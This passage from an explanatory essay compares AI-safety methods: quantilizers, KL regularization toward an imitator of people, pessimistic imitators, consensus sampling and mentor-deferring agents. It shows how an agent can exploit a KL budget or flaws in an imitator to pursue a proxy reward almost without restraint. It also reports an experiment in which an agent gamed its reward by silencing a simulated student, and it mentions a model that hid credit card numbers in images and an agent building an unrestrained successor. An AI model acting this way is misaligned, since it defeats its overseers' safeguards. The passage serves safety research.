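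A measure of unfamiliarity, such as the prediction error that Yu and colleagues use, does not depend on disagreement between an ensemble's members, so it could flag responses that the whole ensemble overrates. It would be less useful on a slippery floor, because the floor looks the same as an ordinary one.

Designers can also check the penalty against known errors. The typical size of an ensemble's disagreement varies from task to task, so *UNIQ* uses conformal calibration, which sets the scale of the penalty from examples with known outcomes. A designer might choose the multiplier that covers 95% of the errors on those examples. This coverage extends to new cases that resemble the examples, but the agent's own choices may not resemble them. Even if they do, one error in twenty remains uncovered, and the agent tends to select those cases. Calibrating on deliberately unfamiliar actions is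 better, but somebody has to try those actions first, and trying E may cause the disaster that the penalty should prevent.

Afrin and Shihab show that one imperfect outside judge is not enough to identify an error that the whole ensemble shares, because the judge's own errors look exactly the same. Two outside judges with independent errors are enough in theory. In practice, the rankings of two such judges had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so they can hardly both have been measuring quality on the open-ended questions. On mathematics, where exact answers can replace one of the judges, 80 pairs of answers were far too few to give a useful limit on the ensemble's error. Afrin and Shihab estimate that about 100,000 pairs would be needed.

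An agent can also compare its predictions with what happens. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the gap between the predicted and actual next view doubled, even though disagreement fell. This check requires no ensemble or list of hypotheses, but it works only after the agent has acted. The agent would detect a slippery floor after the first push, but it would discover Trap only after taking E.

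An agent can avoid that delay by asking for help, but a wrong posterior can stop it from asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor when the mentor might do clearly better than the agent's own worst-case value. With β = 0.95 and Trap mistakenly given probability 0.01, the agent considers only Fine, so E looks safe and the agent expects 20 from it. No mentor could do better than 20 under either hypothesis, so the same mistake leaves the agent with no reason to ask about E.

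Designers can instead require the agent to ask a mentor before any action that nobody has tried, whatever its posterior. This rule would stop the agent from taking E without asking, even if nobody had thought of Trap. But in a complex environment almost every situation is new in some respect, so the agent would have to ask constantly or rely on some measure of similarity, which can be wrong too. A mentor who would never cause a disaster may also fail to recognize a plan that leads to one, as Cohen and Hutter point out. They therefore have the mentor choose the action instead of approving the agent's plan, which is safer but takes more of the mentor's time.

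## When the trusted distribution is wrong

A quantilizer needs no list of hypotheses, but it depends on the base distribution, and its guarantee also depends on k, the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. An error in k changes the guaranteed reward only in proportion to the size of the error. With q = 0.2, the guaranteed reward is 5.25 if k is 0.45 and 4.75 if k is 0.55.

A wrong k can also lead designers to choose the wrong q. If they think k is 0.2, they choose q = 0.2, although q = 0.5 would guarantee 5.7 when k is really 0.45. If they think k is only 0.05, they choose q = 0.05, which means always taking D. They then expect at least 8 but get 0 under Trap, because the small q multiplies their error of 0.4 in k by 20.

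### An imitator that sometimes takes E

Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of trusted human behaviour, as the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out. The natural substitute is a model trained to imitate people. Suppose this model is almost perfect but moves a probability of 0.02 from A to E.

| Action | People | Imitator | 0.2-quantilizer based on people | 0.2-quantilizer based on the imitator |
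|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |

E has the highest proxy reward, so the quantilizer now chooses E one time in ten. The quantilizer's value under Trap falls from 5.25 to 0.65 × 7 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.45. The imitator alone would still get 4.05.

The possible harm has no limit. If E were worth −6,000 under Trap, the quantilizer's value would be about −595. Taylor's bound still holds, but it now applies to the hidden cost under the imitator, which averages 1.89 under Trap. Designers who measured k from the behaviour of real people would get 0.45 and wrongly expect a value of at least 5.75. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit.

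The loss under Trap stays below 0.1 only if the imitator's probability of E is below about 0.0003. Designers would need about 10,000 samples without an E to be 95% confident of this, and they would have to recognize E if it appeared.

A smaller q makes the problem worse, and with q at or below 0.02, the quantilizer always takes E. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that the rarest outputs of a language model may not resemble anything a person would write. The model might, for example, play a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. One commenter considers unsafe training data a bigger concern than the loss of safety from a small q. If some of the recorded people took E, even a perfect imitator would take it too.

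### Close to the imitator but far from the person

The same problem affects KL regularization, which penalizes or limits an agent's KL divergence from a reference policy. Developers often, but not always, use it when training language models by reinforcement learning, with an earlier version of the model as the reference. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows a successful training run without a KL penalty.

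Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, asked what happens when the reference policy only imitates the people the designers trust. Training reduces the KL divergence of the people's behavior from the imitator's. In the example it is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.48), or 0.02 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). It is an average over what people do, so it gives no weight to E, which people never take.

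Safety depends on the agent's divergence from the people, which is averaged over the agent's own actions. The imitator takes E with probability 0.02 and the people never take it, so an agent that always takes E has a divergence of ln(1/0.02) = 3.9 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent's divergence from the people can be infinite however small the agent's and the people's divergences from the imitator are. For example, if the imitator has a tiny probability of taking an action that the people never take, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

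KL budgets are easy to compare with quantilizers. If an event has probability p under the reference policy, making it certain uses ln(1/p) nats. A budget of 4.6 nats therefore lets an agent always do something the reference policy does one time in 100. With 10 nats the figure is one in 22,000, and with 20 nats it is one in 485 million.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

A careful imitator must give some probability to behaviour it has never seen, because it cannot know what a person would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable model and halves a model's prior probability for each extra bit in its program.

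The theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. From then on, some policy earns nearly the highest possible proxy reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed budget. The budget depends on the length of the shortest programs for three things: recognizing the event, calculating the proxy reward, and computing a number that tells the search when a policy is good enough. A small constant covers the rest of the code. The proof works as follows:

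1. For every model of the person, the imitator also considers a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts that the person will follow a policy with nearly the maximum proxy reward.
2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, n, so its prior probability is at least 2⁻ⁿ times the original's.
3. Before the event, the two models make identical predictions. No amount of data on the person's behaviour can change the ratio of their probabilities.
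4. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2⁻ⁿ of the imitator's posterior. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2⁻ⁿ times its probability under the high-reward policy, and the divergence is at most n bits, or 0.69 × n nats.

If n is 30, a budget of 21 nats is enough for the agent to pursue the proxy almost without restraint for the rest of its life. It can imitate the person until the event happens, which uses none of the budget, and then use all of it. The twin resembles the doctored world in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof for their pessimistic agent with a mentor. That agent avoids the event because it prepares for the doctored world, whereas the regularized agent benefits from the twin, which makes extreme behaviour seem slightly more plausible for a human.

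More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step is itself an unprecedented event, and some very distant steps, such as step 2¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

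The proof limits every density ratio to 2ⁿ, so it also applies to quantilizers. With n = 30, a quantilizer over whole courses of action gets at least as much proxy reward as the dangerous policy once q is about one in a billion. But if the imitator gives that policy's behaviour a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 adopts it with a probability of at most one in ten million. A chi-squared penalty would also be much stricter, since the divergence could be about a billion instead of 21.

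Some other measures of distance, such as total variation distance, are worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 on this distance would let an agent move 0.1 of probability from A to E even if the base distribution described people perfectly, but a finite KL budget would not allow this move.

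The theorem's practical importance is less clear. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a real neural network may not give simple but inhuman behaviour as much probability as the ideal imitator does. The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy fits within the budget. The argument that this is dangerous further assumes that such a policy is harmful and that the agent is capable enough to find it.

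### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played the teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified Mixtral model played the student and was also the reference policy for the teacher. A second program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the agent.

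With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. It used much of its budget early in the conversation, and after that, staying silent used little more because the reference model had begun to predict silence. With 10 nats, the agent could only partly silence the student, though it used almost its whole budget trying.

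GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first agent in each pair.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the unmodified model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the unmodified model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling conversation length without raising the budget did not make the agent behave more normally. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

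The experiment is good evidence that an agent can use a modest budget to push a language model into a simple, unwanted pattern, but weaker evidence that a flaw in the imitator was the cause. A budget of 20 nats would allow very strange behaviour even with a perfect model of people. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the agent with 10 nats was further from people than from the model. Their claim is plausible, but they did not measure how often real teachers do this. The experiment also did not include an unprecedented event. In the theorem, the behaviour is simple because it is optimal, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not why silence was simple.

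A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, compares the result to adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool a classifier. The commenter suggests also checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal. This check would probably flag a conversation in which nobody says anything.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

An imitator can also give an action too little probability. This can make the agent miss an opportunity, but it is less dangerous than overrating an action, which can lead to disaster. If the imitator moved all of D's probability to A, the 0.2-quantilizer would take C three quarters of the time and B one quarter. It would earn 6.75 under both hypotheses, whereas the quantilizer based on people earns 7.75 under Fine and 5.25 under Trap.

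Probabilities add up to one, so an imitator that underrates one action must overrate another. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks trained to imitate experts became more certain of their predictions in situations far from the demonstrations. The KL penalty then pulled the agent strongly toward a single poor guess. If the agent's average action differs from the imitator's by 1, reducing the imitator's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the main part of the penalty from 50 to 5,000 nats. An imitator that is too certain in new situations can therefore force the agent into a mistake, although hedging too much allows E.

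Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, avoid both errors by letting the probabilities add up to less than one. At each step, their pessimistic imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the person by posterior probability.
2. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that model and those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the one in CVaR.)
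3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. It uses the leftover probability to ask the person to choose.

Suppose the imitator has two models of the people in the example. The wrong one, which is the imitator from the table above, has a posterior probability of 0.9, and the right one has 0.1. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and gives E a probability of 0.018. With α = 0.05, the pessimistic imitator keeps both models and gives each action the lower of its two probabilities: 0.48 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.15 for C, 0.05 for D and 0 for E. These add up to 0.98, so it asks for help the other 2% of the time.

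Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference policy, a change they sum up as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the true model of the person is among those kept, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person does. The agent's density ratios are then no higher relative to the person than relative to the imitator, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the person. The agent also never takes an action that the person would never take.

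The same argument repairs the quantilizer. If it makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the action's minimum probability, it also makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the person does. The k that designers measure from people is then correct again. In the example, the 0.2-quantilizer makes the same choices as one based on people.

If α is less than δ times the true model's prior probability, the imitator has at least a 1 − δ chance of never discarding that model. For a prior probability of 0.001 and a 1% risk of failure (δ = 0.01), α must be below 0.00001. Designers have to guess the prior probability, and a smaller α makes the imitator keep more models and so ask for help more often.

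These requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over all time, have a finite expected total. They also simulated an imitator replacing a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request from a client, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theoretical limit on the sum of cubes is far looser, at about 10⁵⁰ if all the models start out equally probable. The simulation is encouraging, but its task was easy because the true model was among those considered and the same three kinds of client request kept recurring.

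### Maxmin inside the base distribution

Taking the lowest probability over a set of models is a form of maxmin. An imaginary adversary chooses a model of the person separately for each action, much as the adversary in a robust Markov decision process chooses separately in each state. A quantilizer based on the pessimistic imitator therefore still needs a list of hypotheses, but about the person instead of the world.

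This list may be easier to supply than a set of worlds. Maxmin over worlds avoids E only if the set contains a world, such as Trap, in which E is bad. The pessimistic imitator avoids E if one of the kept models gives zero probability to the person taking it, even if that model doesn't include the reason. But if every kept model gives E a probability of at least 0.02, the minimum is also at least 0.02, and the quantilizer again takes E one time in ten. The method protects only against mistakes about the person. If the person sometimes takes E by mistake, an accurate model includes that mistake.

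A milder way to combine models is to penalize divergence from several reference policies. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to penalizing divergence from one combined policy. With equal weights, the combined policy is proportional to the geometric mean of the originals. If two models give E probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0002, the geometric mean is 0.002 before rescaling, while the minimum is 0.0002. The combined probabilities must sum to one, so this method leaves no probability for asking for help and can still give an action too much probability.

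Even a correct pessimistic imitator may be too restrictive. Commenters on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* object that people want advanced AI to do things they could not do themselves. One notes that someone might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would take some of the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance, and aim for an agent that is decently superhuman without being catastrophic.

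### Can anyone build it?

Nobody can yet compute a pessimistic imitator for a realistic task. To take the minimum, a program has to find every model with enough posterior probability, and in Solomonoff induction every computable model is a candidate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that the imitator becomes computable if the models are limited to programs that run in linear time, but there are still far too many to check. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Kohli found that language models make correlated errors, so such an argument would probably be hard to make.

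Long outputs are another obstacle. If an imitator has a 2% chance of asking for help at each word, only about one in 24,000 attempts at a 500-word answer would finish without a request for help.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method for a short list of existing models. Designers assume that some number s of the models are safe, but they don't need to know which ones. The program picks a model at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. If it rejects the response, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. The probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average probability of one across the s safest models, whatever counts as unsafe. With s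 = 1 and R = 1, the probability of each response is the lowest that any of the models gives it, as in the pessimistic imitator.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would produce such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never produced one. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts at R = 1 and answered all of them at R = 4. The test favoured the method because the two honest sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may agree so little on long texts that the method would almost never answer. Consensus sampling also does not search for a high reward. Combining it with a quantilizer would add that search, but would multiply the two limits on risk.

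*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes its expected reward under a Bayesian mixture of all computable worlds, without using an imitator. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that rewards could fall to −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is two million, a one-in-a-million chance of getting −L forever is enough to trigger this.

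For a large enough L, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. If short programs can describe the mentors, the agent also never takes an action that all of them would rule out, which is close to what the pessimistic imitator achieves. But L has to double for every extra bit in the description of the event, and the limit on how often the mentor must step in grows with L. If the true world has a prior probability of 0.001, the discount factor is 0.99 and L is two million, that limit is about 1.4 billion times.

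This agent is not computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave approximations and experiments to future work. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
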